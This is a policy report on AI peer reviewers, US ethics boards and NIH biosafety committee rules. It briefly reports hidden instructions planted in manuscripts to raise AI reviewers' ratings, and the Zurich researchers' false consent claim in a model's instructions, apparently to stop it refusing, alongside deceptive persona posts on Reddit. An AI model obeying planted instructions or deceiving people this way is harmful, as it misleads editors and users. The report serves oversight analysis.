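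These results don't conflict. The 27.1 percent is for an AI model and a person, while the 21.0 percent is for two AI models, which can resemble each other closely without resembling people. The percentages also have different denominators. Suppose two people each make nine criticisms, about the average in the study, and share two. Each has made 22 percent of the other's points, but only two of the 81 possible pairs of criticisms match, or 2.5 percent.

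The AI reviews were shorter, with about four criticisms each, which raises the share of matching pairs. If two AI reviews had one point in common, one of their 16 pairs would match, or 6 percent. But 21 percent of 16 is more than three matching pairs, so two AI reviews of the same paper typically overlap heavily.

A panel of similar models therefore adds less than its size suggests. If three AI models each made 27 percent of a person's points independently, together they would make about 61 percent, but they actually made 46 percent. The models commented on 83 percent of the places in the papers that people criticized, but often raised a different objection. A journal that replaced three people with three AI models would get comments on most of the same figures and sections but lose more than half of the specific criticisms.

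Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel makes more sense. Twenty-six percent of the AI criticisms were ones no human reviewer had made, and the scientists judged 82 percent of those to be correct, though a smaller share were highly significant.

### Tests with planted errors

Testers who plant errors in a paper know which errors a reviewer should find, so they don't have to treat human reviews as the standard. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues had AI systems insert 357 errors into copies of 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning (*Auditing AI peer reviewers*, 2026). The errors were wrong numbers, faulty equations, misreported citations and general inconsistencies, in subtle, clear and blatant forms. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues altered papers in eight fields, from econometrics to genomics (*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, 2026). Litvak planted 100 errors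 in ten psychology papers, some by deleting a detail that a reader would need (*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, 2026).

The best systems caught 71 percent of the errors in astrophysics, 81 percent in machine learning, 72 percent across the eight fields and 71 percent in psychology. GPT-5.5 produced all of these results except the one in astrophysics, where Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, Skepthical, built from several companies' models, did best. When they gave GPT-5.5 shorter instructions, Skepthical's lead fell to less than two percentage points.

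These scores look much better than the *BMJ* reviewers' three errors out of nine, but the errors were of different kinds, and none of these researchers tested human reviewers on the altered papers.

The model and instructions an editor chooses strongly affect how many errors an AI reviewer catches. Given the same one-sentence request to review the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 caught 60 percent of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 37 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12 percent. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's rate to 37 percent and Claude Code's from 29 to 61 percent. Claude Code is a version of Claude that can write and run programs. It could do so in both cases but ran them only when given the detailed instructions.

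In astrophysics, the systems were weakest at checking citations. Most caught no more than 27 percent of misreported citations, while Skepthical, which has to fetch and read each cited paper, caught 47 percent. Claude Code could have fetched the papers too, but never did. In machine learning, several models caught nearly 60 percent, probably because their training had covered the literature.

Omissions are even harder for AI reviewers to find. Seven of Litvak's errors were missed by every system, and all seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and all participant exclusions. Without it, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked. A careful reviewer would ask about this, but none of the AI systems did.

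Different models miss different errors when there is no limit on how many problems they can list. Six models together caught 83 percent of the errors in Nguyen and colleagues' test, and Litvak's systems together caught 93 out of 100. But somebody has to read the comments, and the 11 systems that Litvak ranks made 3,641 of them on ten papers, or about 364 per paper, many presumably duplicates.

Litvak did not check how many of those comments were wrong. Zubeldia and colleagues ran their systems on unaltered papers and judged that, for most systems, fewer than 10 percent of objections were clearly false. Objections to equations were much less reliable. Among the leading systems, 30 percent of these objections were false in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning. Nguyen and colleagues also put their review tool online, where users approved of 1.44 comments for every one they disapproved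 of. Users complained mostly about false alarms and trivial points.

Older and smaller models do far worse. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two open models, which anyone can download and run, on 145 errors in submissions to ICLR. They caught 12 percent, or 22 percent when told to check for contradictions. Supplying the figures lowered the detection rate, and half of the reviews written without access to the figures described them anyway. In *ProReviewer* (2026), review systems built on open models caught between 15 and 27 percent of errors in findings, results and conclusions. These low rates are a problem for journals that want to keep manuscripts confidential by running a model on their own computers. Newer open models seem to be closing the gap, though, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash catching 56 percent of errors in Nguyen and colleagues' test.

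### Ratings are less reliable than criticisms

To help editors with desk rejection, AI needs to tell strong papers from weak ones. Alharbi's two models gave papers average scores between 7.0 and 8.1 out of 10, whether the conference's reviewers had rated them highly or poorly. The reviewers' averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) also found that AI models rated papers higher than people did. One of the models, Llama, used phrases such as "highly recommend" in 47 of 50 reviews without being asked for a recommendation.

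In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) had six newer models rate the same 150 submissions to ICLR's 2027 conference. The models' average ratings ranged from 3.95 to 8.43 on a ten-point scale, and they disagreed considerably about which papers were better.

Rankings from a single model can still be useful. Nguyen and colleagues compared strong papers with weak ones, as judged by citations, awards and review scores, and their best system made more comments on the weaker paper 83 percent of the time. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), a finance paper that an AI model scored one standard deviation higher was 2.9 percentage points more likely to appear in a top-three finance journal within two years, on a base rate of 6.5 percent. Even so, most of the papers the model scored highly would not have been published there.

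### AI-written papers and famous authors

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI reviewers prefer AI-written papers, which would give authors who use AI an unfair advantage. AI models wrote papers on the same topics as 100 real ICLR submissions and made up the experimental results, because running the experiments would have cost too much. Three AI reviewers still rated these papers 0.14 to 0.33 points higher than the real submissions.

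Thirteen annotators with graduate training compared 15 pairs of papers without knowing who had written them. They preferred the human paper in 57 percent of judgments and the AI paper in 33 percent. Li and colleagues had picked the pairs in which the AI reviewers favored the AI paper most, so people and AI reviewers probably disagree less across all the papers.

This bias is harder to find at real conferences. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analyzed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* At ICLR, reviewers who used AI rated human-written papers 0.25 points higher than reviewers who did not, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. But the AI-assisted papers were weaker on average, and reviewers who used AI were more lenient toward weak papers of every kind. The apparent favoritism disappeared once the analysis controlled for paper quality. Reviews written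 entirely by AI gave such similar ratings that they barely separated good papers from bad ones.

AI reviewers can rate a paper lower when it discloses that AI did the research. Leysen and colleagues changed only each paper's statement about how its authors had used AI. All six AI reviewers gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done everything. Three also gave significantly lower ratings when it said that an AI agent had run the experiments and drafted the text under the authors' supervision. Disclosing help with writing, code or research made no significant difference. The researchers then simulated a conference where one AI reviewer made all the decisions and only one accepted paper at a time disclosed the use of an agent. Where the penalty was statistically significant, disclosure led to the rejection of an extra 8 to 18 percent of the accepted papers. Authors at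 such a conference would have a reason to understate their use of AI.

Evidence is mixed on whether AI reviewers favor famous authors. Human reviewers who can see names may favor well-known researchers and leading universities, and *Need or Reputation?* (2026) cites simulations in which AI reviewers did the same. But when Alharbi attached either prestigious or invented minor institutions to the same papers, average scores changed by less than 0.1 points. The finance results didn't depend on the authors' standing either. Either way, a journal can avoid most of the problem by removing names before the AI reads the paper.

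### Manipulated manuscripts

Authors can also try to influence an AI reviewer. Leysen and colleagues cite research in which hidden instructions raised a paper's rating, and an editor can scan for these, as the organizers of Agents4Science did. Ordinary rewriting can also raise a rating, and an editor can't scan for it. When Li and colleagues had an AI model rewrite 40 percent of the text in human-written papers without changing the results, the average rating rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Their simulated conference accepted papers that scored at least 6, so the average paper would still have failed, but some just below the cutoff would have passed. *Style over Substance?* (2026) likewise shows that changing the wording can shift an AI review when the research stays the same.

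A quarter of a point can decide which papers a conference accepts when many score close to the cutoff. The gap between a lenient model and a strict one is much larger, but a conference would normally use the same model for every paper.

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) argues for safeguards against both the models' own biases and deliberate attacks. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest combining models from different companies and relying on checks that a person can repeat, such as running code or opening the cited paper. They acknowledge that this reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Such checks are harder to fool because rewording a paper doesn't fix errors in its numbers. Editors can also use an AI reviewer's specific criticisms without a rating, as AAAI did.

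### What AI checks well, and how long a test result lasts

AI systems now probably match or beat most human reviewers at comparing numbers across a paper, repeating calculations, checking statistical assumptions and reading source code. The best systems caught 91 percent of planted numerical errors in both fields that Zubeldia and colleagues tested. AI systems also find many errors in equations, but they raise false alarms, so a person or a program has to confirm each error they report.

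People are still better than AI reviewers at noticing what a paper leaves out, knowing what a field considers normal and judging how much a flaw matters. Newer models may be getting worse at judging flaws. In *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026) tested four recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on conference papers with long appendices, where authors put supporting detail. On submissions to ICLR 2027, 62 percent of the models' criticisms drew at least partly on the appendix, compared with 8.4 percent of human reviewers' criticisms in earlier years. For GPT-5, an older model, the share was below 30 percent. Mistakes in an appendix can be serious, and the human reviews were of papers that could have somewhat shorter appendices. But the study also found that the models mostly raised small technical points and rarely questioned a paper's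 central idea.

Test results go out of date within months, sometimes because newer models do worse. Kim and colleagues also tested newer versions of the three models that the scientists had judged, using an automated version of their test that combines accuracy with coverage of the human reviewers' best points. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about the same as Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse than Gemini 3.0 Pro. In Litvak's test, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 errors and the older Opus 4.6 caught 59, though a gap that small could be due to chance. None of the planted-error tests covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

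Publishing a test can also make it unreliable, because the answers can end up in the next model's training data. Litvak addresses this by planting errors in ten new papers. A GPT-5.5 review in that test cost about 30 cents, so a journal could afford to plant errors in its own recent papers and repeat the test whenever it changes models. It could also send the same papers to some of its human reviewers to see how many of the errors they catch.

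## Can ethics boards for human research keep pace?

Editors can test human or AI reviewers by planting errors in papers, but the US agencies that oversee ethics boards have no comparable test of whether boards protect people. The agencies also have poor data on boards' workloads, and none of it shows that AI has increased the number of study plans. AI is more likely to strain boards by making each study larger and easier to change partway through, as happened when researchers in Zurich had a language model argue with strangers on Reddit.

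### How many boards, and how much work

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, has made the most thorough count of US ethics boards. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that about 2,300 boards reviewed federally funded or regulated research as of April 2021. Universities ran 56 percent of them. Only 2 percent were independent boards, which don't belong to any organization that does or sponsors research and typically charge for their reviews.

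Independent boards reviewed 48 percent of research on experimental drugs in 2021, up from 25 percent in 2012. University boards reviewed 42 percent in 2021. By those figures, the average independent board handled about 30 times as much drug research as the average university board. The comparison is rough because some registered boards meet far more often than others and the pandemic had slowed university research.

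No one has a reliable count of the study plans each board reviews. Boards report a number when they register with the federal Office for Human Research Protections, but the office doesn't check it. The Government Accountability Office found 96 organizations that had reported the same number for each of their boards. One had added up the plans reviewed by its eight boards and entered the total for each one.

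The registration form has no question about how long approvals take, so registration data can't show whether exempt, expedited or full reviews are getting slower. Boards keep their own records, and most of the measures 11 organizations described to GAO concerned volume, turnaround time, customer satisfaction or compliance with the rules.

There is better evidence that boards disagree about the same study. In a Federal Register proposal (2022), the Food and Drug Administration cites work by Greene and Geiger on studies that several boards had reviewed. The boards followed different procedures, required different consent forms and allowed different ways of recruiting and rewarding participants. Meeting all these demands left less grant money for the research. These differences show that some of the work was wasteful or arbitrary, but not which board was right.

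### Few inspections, and fewer since 2025

Federal inspectors are the main outside check on boards. From 2010 to 2021, the FDA completed about 133 inspections a year and OHRP about seven, most of them in response to complaints. OHRP aims for three or four routine inspections a year. At four a year, it would need about 410 years to inspect all 1,641 organizations whose boards it oversees.

The FDA found its most serious class of violation in 4 percent of inspections, while OHRP found that the board had broken the rules in 52 percent of its routine inspections. The two agencies classify problems differently, but OHRP also inspects more thoroughly. An FDA inspection covers up to three study plans, while an OHRP team of eight to ten people reads the files of 30 to 50 studies and sits in on a board meeting. Inspectors on a shorter visit would probably miss some of the problems that OHRP finds.

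OHRP had about 21 staff when GAO examined it, three or four of whom worked on compliance. After a participant in a study at the New York State Psychiatric Institute died by suicide, OHRP's investigation took 60 to 70 percent of the compliance division's time, its former director told the health news site STAT, in a report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society.

The office had shrunk to about 10 people by the spring of 2025, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen. The office's director lost her job that July, as Defino (2025) reported in *Klote’s Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to ‘Fix’ OHRP, the Common Rule*.

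According to OHRP's *DCO Activity Data*, active cases fell from 10 to 3, none of them routine, between the first quarter of fiscal 2025 and the first quarter of fiscal 2026, while complaints about research on people rose from 25 to 47. Because complaints nearly doubled, a shortage of investigators is a likelier explanation for the drop in cases than a drop in problems.

### Larger studies, and studies that no board sees

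GAO notes that the number of studies involving people has risen every year since 2007, so the growth began long before chatbots. The registry's counts are too unreliable to show an AI effect even if there were one. Any effect should also be smaller than at journals, because AI can draft a study plan in minutes but the researcher still has to find volunteers, staff and money, which someone writing a paper from a public dataset doesn't need.

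Research on public datasets usually doesn't need a board's approval either. The Common Rule exempts studies that reuse publicly available information about people, so the formulaic papers on the NHANES health survey would normally have needed no approval. This exemption reduces boards' work, but it also means that nobody reviews those studies until someone submits a paper.

AI can make the studies that boards do review much larger. If a student interviews 40 people about grief, and one interview in 500 causes serious distress, she will probably harm nobody. If a chatbot holds the same interview with 40,000 people, about 80 will be seriously distressed, yet the board still receives one application and may well spend the same amount of time on it. HHS told GAO that the number of participants and the level of risk matter in deciding which boards to inspect, but OHRP doesn't collect either systematically.

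A study run by software is also easy to change. A researcher would have to retrain 20 human interviewers to change their questions, but she can rewrite a chatbot's instructions in an afternoon. The Common Rule requires the board to approve most changes before they take effect, which works only if she reports them. Most minimal-risk studies no longer get a yearly review, so the board may not learn of a change any other way.

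Federal rules don't require ethics board review for some experiments. For example, a company that uses its own money to test a persuasive chatbot on its own customers generally doesn't need review, unless it is studying something the FDA regulates, such as a medical device.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In April 2025, the moderators of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them, told members that they had unknowingly been part of an experiment. A University of Zurich team had tested whether a language model could change their minds by posting more than a thousand comments under invented identities, without telling members that a machine was writing to them. One account posed as a survivor of sexual assault, another as a trauma counselor and a third as a Black man who disagreed with the Black Lives Matter movement, according to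 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

The university's ethics committee had approved a milder version of the study, in which the model would make arguments based on values. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, in the University of Melbourne's magazine Pursuit, explains that the researchers then switched, without asking the committee to approve the change, to personalized replies that used AI guesses about each person's age, race, gender, politics and location.

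In the model's instructions, the researchers also falsely told it that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, so it need not worry about ethics or privacy, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. They presumably did this to stop the model from refusing.

The committee had doubts even about the version of the study it saw. A university spokesperson said the committee had warned the researchers that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that its decisions were not legally binding (404 Media, *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The researchers did not follow the recommendations (Retraction Watch, *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning*, 2025).

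The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject's importance justified it and that asking for consent in advance was impractical. They said they had personalized replies using only broad demographic traits. The Decoder points out that this doesn't fully match their preregistered plan, which called for the model to use personal information to make its arguments more persuasive.

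Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university at first stood by its approval, though it had given the lead researcher a formal warning. The committee judged the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish their results. A data protection official told the Swiss broadcaster Swissinfo that the apparent profiling of users worried her, but that she first had to establish whether to investigate the university or the individual researchers. The committee promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

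More reviewing hours would probably not have prevented this. The committee saw the difficulty and said so, but it had no power to insist and no way to notice that the study had changed. If the researchers had already written the model's exact instructions, the committee could have caught the false claim about consent by asking to see them. It could also have allowed only the first 50 comments and read them before allowing the rest. That would have taken a few more hours, but it would have shown the committee how the researchers were actually running the study.

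### One board for a trial at many sites

When 20 hospitals take part in one trial, 20 boards may each review the same plan. If each board has twelve members who spend an hour on it, as in the earlier invented example, the reviews take 240 hours instead of the 12 that one board would need. Federal health agencies want a single board to do this work.

NIH has generally expected the multi-site studies it funds to use a single ethics board since January 2018, and the Common Rule has required this of federally funded multi-site research since January 2020. Exceptions apply when another law, including tribal law, requires more reviews, or when the funding agency decides that a single board isn't appropriate. Companies fund most of the trials that the FDA regulates, and those trials have no such requirement, though the FDA proposed one in September 2022.

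The FDA argues in the Federal Register that additional boards cause delay without better protecting participants. If one site's board requires a change to the consent form, every other site's board may have to review the new version. The FDA's best figures come from the National Cancer Institute, which runs a central board. After a major change to a trial forced a temporary closure, sites using the central board reopened in under 48 hours on average, while sites using their own boards took 40.5 days. Sites that joined the central board may already have been better organized, but that is unlikely to explain a 20-fold difference.

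The FDA estimates the net savings at between $87 million and $882 million a year. Hospitals would still have to sign agreements with the central board and tell it about local conditions. Such a wide range suggests that nobody knows how much of the work would move elsewhere rather than disappear.

The FDA's proposal to require a single board has moved slowly. In June 2026, almost four years after the proposal, HHS announced Operation TrialBlazer, a program to bring clinical trials back to the United States. The program's roadmap lists the single-board requirement only as a potential rulemaking, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

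Using a single board also removes the chance for another board to catch a mistake it missed. If each board has a 30 percent chance of noticing a certain flaw, the chance that at least one of five independent boards will notice it is 83 percent. Real boards read the same documents and probably share blind spots, so the true gain is smaller. Still, the repeated reviews that the FDA wants to eliminate are also how a problem found by one board becomes known at the other sites.

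### Boards that sponsors pay

A single-board rule would probably send more work to independent boards, which have the most experience of reviewing for many sites. Critics worry that a board paid for each study it reviews has a reason to please the company that sends the studies, because the company can take the next one elsewhere. The FDA's proposal doesn't specify who would choose the board. In federally funded research, by contrast, the agency selects the board or approves one proposed by the lead institution.

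The market is also concentrated. GAO counted 31 organizations running independent boards in April 2021 and estimated that 19 remained when it wrote its report, partly because private equity firms had invested in mergers. In *Government Watchdog Report Reveals Conflicts of Interest and Flawed Oversight* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2023), the senators who requested the GAO report said that this made conflicts of interest worse.

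The evidence against independent boards is suggestive but thin. In an undercover test that GAO reported in 2009, one of three independent boards approved a study of a fictitious medical device, and that board later closed. The FDA found its most serious class of violation in 7 percent of its inspections of independent boards, compared with 4 percent overall. But the rate was higher, at 10 percent, for boards that private organizations run for themselves. University boards have conflicts too, because universities have a financial interest in their researchers' grants.

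Inspecting these boards more often should take little extra work, because there are few of them. In fiscal 2023 and 2024, they reviewed about half of FDA-regulated clinical research but made up less than 5 percent of the boards that the FDA chose to inspect, according to GAO's follow-up. The agency now plans to inspect each of them at least once every five years. Inspecting every board that often would take more than 300 inspections a year, three times what the agency can manage.

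### AI help for applicants and boards

Porsdam Mann and colleagues want to keep ethics boards and give them specialized AI tools. They would train a language model further on ethics literature and the board's past decisions, and let it look up current rules and local policies. The model would check that an application is complete and consistent, prepare a preliminary analysis and find similar cases the board has already decided. People would make the difficult judgments and the final decision.

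The search for similar cases addresses a weakness, because many boards have no searchable record of their past decisions. It could make one board more consistent over time, but it wouldn't resolve disagreements between boards, since a model trained on a lenient board's decisions would be lenient too.

In the main test that Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite, four general-purpose models gave encouraging results. Each identified several of the ethical issues in seven case studies, but they left out important ones. Case studies are tidier than real applications, in which the problem may be a missing document or a contradiction between two forms. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the results are a poor guide to what they would miss today. Porsdam Mann and colleagues call for pilot studies.

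Appalachian State University, in North Carolina, took a more modest step in June 2025, when it introduced a tool that reads a draft application and, in 15 to 30 seconds, returns comments on inconsistencies, unclear passages and whether the study might be exempt. According to the university's *Introducing the App State IRB AI Proofreading Tool*, more than 80 percent of the applications it receives each year need some kind of edit.

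If a board gets 500 applications a year and its staff spend half an hour on each of the 400 that need edits, they spend 200 hours. A tool that fixed half of those 400 before they reached staff would save 100 hours and shorten the wait for researchers. The announcement includes no figures on whether this has happened. The tool would not save board members much time, because they spend most of it on properly completed applications that raise hard ethical questions.

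The tool's comment on exemption is its riskiest feature. OHRP advises that researchers shouldn't decide for themselves whether their study is exempt, because they have an obvious interest in the answer. The university tells applicants that the tool doesn't replace official review. But a researcher can keep rewording a study's description until the tool suggests that the study is exempt, much as authors can revise a paper until an AI reviewer raises no more objections.

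Porsdam Mann and colleagues also worry that members will think less carefully about a study if they believe an AI system has already done the hard part. A program might be more useful for monitoring studies after approval, when boards do little. It could compare the approved plan with the registered one and with the model's current instructions, and alert the board to differences. This comparison might have revealed the Zurich study's move to personalized replies.

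### The case for slower, local review

Most opponents of NIH's draft single-board policy were universities and the organizations that represent them. They argued that local review matters. A board at the hospital where a trial takes place may know that many of its patients don't read English well, or that a researcher has too many studies to supervise. Porsdam Mann and colleagues want AI assistance, but they agree that participants' education, income and culture can affect which risks are acceptable and how to ask for consent properly. They think local knowledge matters most in social and behavioral research.

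The FDA replies that a local site can send such information to the central board without repeating the whole review. It also cites a study that found institutions objected to a single board partly because they confused the board's job with the institution's other duties. A hospital can still refuse to take part in a trial, or stop an overloaded researcher from joining it, even if another board has approved the plan.

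The FDA's answer suits drug trials, where every site follows the same plan, better than it suits a study of one community. But in online research, the researchers' local committee may be remote from the community being studied, as the Zurich committee was. The forum's moderators could have told it immediately that members would object.

Local review doesn't guarantee a careful reading either. From 2004 to 2009, a trial at 22 US sites compared higher and lower oxygen levels in premature infants, and more infants died at the lower levels. In 2013, the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) concluded that the board at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, the lead site, had approved consent forms that didn't describe the foreseeable risks, including death. OHRP then suspended its action against the university while it worked out guidance on which risks count as foreseeable.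 It issued a draft in 2014 and was still finalizing it in January 2023.

### Whether faster approval is better approval

Australia lets certain trials go ahead once an ethics committee has reviewed them and the sponsor has notified the national regulator, without waiting for the regulator to assess the data. This is faster, but more depends on the committee. In the United States, a House committee has encouraged the FDA to test a similar system, and Senator Bill Cassidy has proposed a pilot for low-risk early trials, according to the law firm Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials*.

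US politicians are also worried about losing trials to China. The FDA's then commissioner said in April 2026 that it took about 380 days in the United States, and 220 in China, to get from a first meeting request to permission to start testing a new drug in people. Those figures measure the regulator's process, so a faster ethics board would do little to close the gap. Part of Operation TrialBlazer would have outside institutions help companies run the ethics review alongside the FDA's review, which would shorten the wait without giving the board less time.

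The effect of speeding up the review itself is harder to judge. The FDA says a single board would save time without weakening protection, and universities say local boards protect people better, but neither has measured protection. GAO suggested ways to measure it, including having boards audit one another, surveying participants and sending boards mock study plans. Sending mock plans would work like planting errors in a paper, and sending the same plan to a slow board and a fast one would test both claims.

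HHS asked its advisory committee on human research for ideas and received recommendations in October 2023. As of GAO's last update in mid-2024, the agencies were still collecting comments on them. The administration disbanded the committee the following spring, according to Public Citizen.

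## Can biosafety committees keep pace?

The need to find volunteers limits how fast research on people can grow. Laboratory research is less constrained, because machines can run experiments day and night, and AI systems can now plan the experiments and operate the machines. Biosafety committees, which approve work with biological hazards before it starts, can probably cope if they approve routine work by category and reserve their meetings for unusual projects. But US rules mainly apply to institutions that take federal money, so some new laboratories may have no committee at all.

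### Who sits on a committee, and what its minutes can show

The draft rules in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) call for a biosafety committee to have at least five members who can judge the risks of an experiment to staff, the public and the environment. Two of them must represent the surrounding community and have no other tie to the institution. If the institution works at either of the two highest of the four containment levels, its biological safety officer, who inspects laboratories and investigates accidents, must also have a vote. Members can't review projects they work on or have a financial stake in.

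The community seats can be hard to fill. ABSA International (2026), the professional association for biosafety staff, told NIH in March that the agency's current limits on how far away these members can live, and on perceived conflicts of interest, shrink the pool of candidates.

The draft sets no minimum number of meetings. It requires committees to approve each meeting's minutes by the next meeting and then post them. Committees have had to publish minutes since June 2025, so anyone can count the projects on a meeting's agenda. If a committee covered 16 projects in a two-hour meeting, for example, it would spend an average of seven and a half minutes on each. That would be reasonable if two members had already spent an hour on each project, but alarming if members were seeing the documents for the first time. Minutes are therefore better evidence of how many projects a committee handled,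 and which questions it recorded asking, than of how thoroughly it reviewed them.

Biosafety professionals who answered ABSA International's surveys in 2025 and 2026 described big differences between institutions. One safety officer wrote that committees have good staff and software where leaders care about safety, but "minimal support" and a lot of box-checking elsewhere. Another complained that the current guidelines are so unclear that many committees review much more than they need to. A third, whose comment drew 12 endorsements, wanted committees to have the same power as ethics boards and feared that administrators with no laboratory experience would approve work without scrutiny. Because respondents chose whether to comment, these views can't show how common the problems are. They suggest that committees could save some time if NIH told them what they don't need to review.

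### What the draft NIH policy would change

The draft would extend the rules from engineered genetic material to laboratory research on all biohazards that could harm people, including natural bacteria and viruses that cause disease, toxins, and prions (misfolded proteins that can cause brain disease). It would also cover organisms whose genes researchers have altered with chemicals or radiation. These additions would increase committees' workload, although some already review such work voluntarily. The draft would drop genetically modified plants and plant diseases that don't affect people, which would help agricultural universities most.

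In exchange, the new rules would let committees authorize one member or a small group to approve several kinds of low-risk work, such as research with well-studied cell lines or with natural microbes from risk group 2. (NIH sorts microbes into four risk groups, with group 4 the most dangerous.) Committees currently can't let one member approve a project on everyone's behalf, according to a comparison NIH (2026) published with the draft. The delegate would have to tell the committee about each approval and could refer anything doubtful to the full group.

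Whether the exchange saves time depends on what share of projects the committee can delegate. Suppose a committee of ten reviews 200 projects a year. Two members read each one for an hour, and all ten then discuss it for ten minutes, which takes about 730 hours a year. The wider scope adds 60 projects, but a single delegate now reviews each low-risk one in an hour. If half of the 260 projects are low-risk, the total falls to about 610 hours. If only a quarter are, it rises to 780. In this example, the committee breaks even when it can delegate just under a third of its projects.

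Under the draft, some researchers doing low-risk work may have to ask for permission they don't need now. Its lowest tier, which includes research with genetically modified microbes from the safest group, requires a delegate's approval before work begins. ABSA International had proposed registration alone, or an exemption, as options for the simplest work. It also wanted delegates to handle well-understood manipulations of risk group 2 microbes, which the draft mostly leaves to the full committee.

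Approvals would last three years at most, after which a laboratory would have to resubmit the project from the beginning. A committee with 600 active projects would have to review about 200 of them a year even if nobody proposed anything new.

Two other changes would reduce the committees' workload. Committees could lower the containment level for research on risk group 2 microbes without asking NIH, and they could reuse NIH's earlier decisions about more dangerous microbes. They would also stop reviewing some clinical trials that use engineered genetic material, but would still review those in which the product can, for example, spread from the patient, copy itself or insert itself into the patient's DNA.

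The four-year assurance is mostly an administrative change. Institutions now register their committee with NIH and file updates every year. Instead, they would send NIH a written promise to comply, which NIH would have to approve, and keep the list of members current on their own websites. This would spare institutions a yearly filing but hardly change the hours that members spend on reviews. The bigger risk is a backlog at NIH, because no institution could do research under the policy until NIH had approved its assurance. If most institutions applied at about the same time, their applications would back up.

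Incident reporting would probably add the most new paperwork. Institutions would have to notify NIH of serious incidents within 24 hours or as soon as they learned of them, and send a full report within 30 days. Serious incidents include possible laboratory infections, any incident at the two highest containment levels, and breaches such as working without approval. At the second-lowest level, the draft is more lenient than the current rule, because institutions would have to tell NIH only about exposures that need treatment specific to the microbe. But the committee would still review lesser incidents, such as a mouse bite, and the institution would post all the reports publicly on a required template.

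Unlike faster approval, that work lets a committee hear about a laboratory after approving its plan, so it and other committees can learn whether its judgment was sound. The draft would also create a national center to analyze incidents and collect confidential reports of near misses. NIH could not use a voluntary report to punish an institution unless the incident had caused an infection or a release into the environment.

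### What biosafety professionals asked for

ABSA International wrote its letter before the draft came out, so the letter doesn't show what biosafety staff thought of the draft. The draft includes several things they had asked for, such as a wider scope, delegated review and keeping risk groups. ABSA also asked NIH to set expectations for funding biosafety oversight comparable to those for ethics boards and animal research committees, and to choose deadlines that match the available resources. The draft makes institutions responsible for training and compliance but doesn't specify staffing or budget levels.

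Members of the University of Chicago's committee, which oversees several trials that transfer genes into patients, met NIH officials in February. According to NIH's summary (2026), some wanted low-risk gene-transfer trials to skip committee review, and some wanted institutions to be allowed to lower containment without involving NIH. The draft partly meets both requests. Attendees also acknowledged that institutions differ in expertise, which is the main argument against giving every committee more freedom. They thought reporting should depend on the risk of an exposure, not on broad categories, but the draft still requires a report of any incident at the highest containment levels.

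Comments on the draft closed on October 19, 2026. The policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version, so even one published in December would not apply until June 2027. Until then, the current guidelines remain in force and committees can't delegate.

### Why AI could bring more work and less experienced people

GovAI, an AI policy research organization, argues in *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* that biosafety committees and their equivalents will matter more. It says accidents deserve more attention because AI is likely to increase the speed and amount of biological work and the number of people attempting it. Most discussion of AI and biology concerns people who want to cause harm. Some of the people and groups doing this work will be in what GovAI calls a gray zone, such as hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories that mean no harm but have no safety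 staff.

Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks in which an AI-driven system tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in two months. The system cut the cost of producing a protein by about 40 percent from an earlier benchmark. A biosafety committee wouldn't review each mixture separately, since they are all variations on one experiment. But the example shows that a committee can't keep pace by reading faster, because even at one minute per mixture, a member would need more than 600 hours.

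Automation should reduce exposures per experiment because robots can't be infected, so accidents won't necessarily rise in proportion to the number of experiments. But automation may also introduce new kinds of accidents, such as a leak that nobody is present to notice. GovAI's claim that more activity may raise the total risk is plausible, but it depends on whether the number of experiments grows faster than the accident rate falls.

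The evidence on inexperienced users is weaker. At the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, scientists can spend weeks with an engineer turning an idea into steps for a robot called Big Kahuna. PNNL (2026) reports that its researchers set out to build AI agents that would make the robot accessible to more people. This shows that developers want to lower the barrier, but not how far they have lowered it for someone with no training. Reducing the engineer's role could also remove a safety check, since an engineer who spends weeks on an experiment has plenty of time to notice that something about it is unsafe.

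### AutoDNA and where a committee could step in

With AutoDNA, built at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and reported in *Nature* in 2026, a user describes an experiment in ordinary language, and AI agents plan it and coordinate the instruments that carry it out (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*). In demonstrations, the system found better conditions for making DNA, and it stored a digital message in DNA and read it back.

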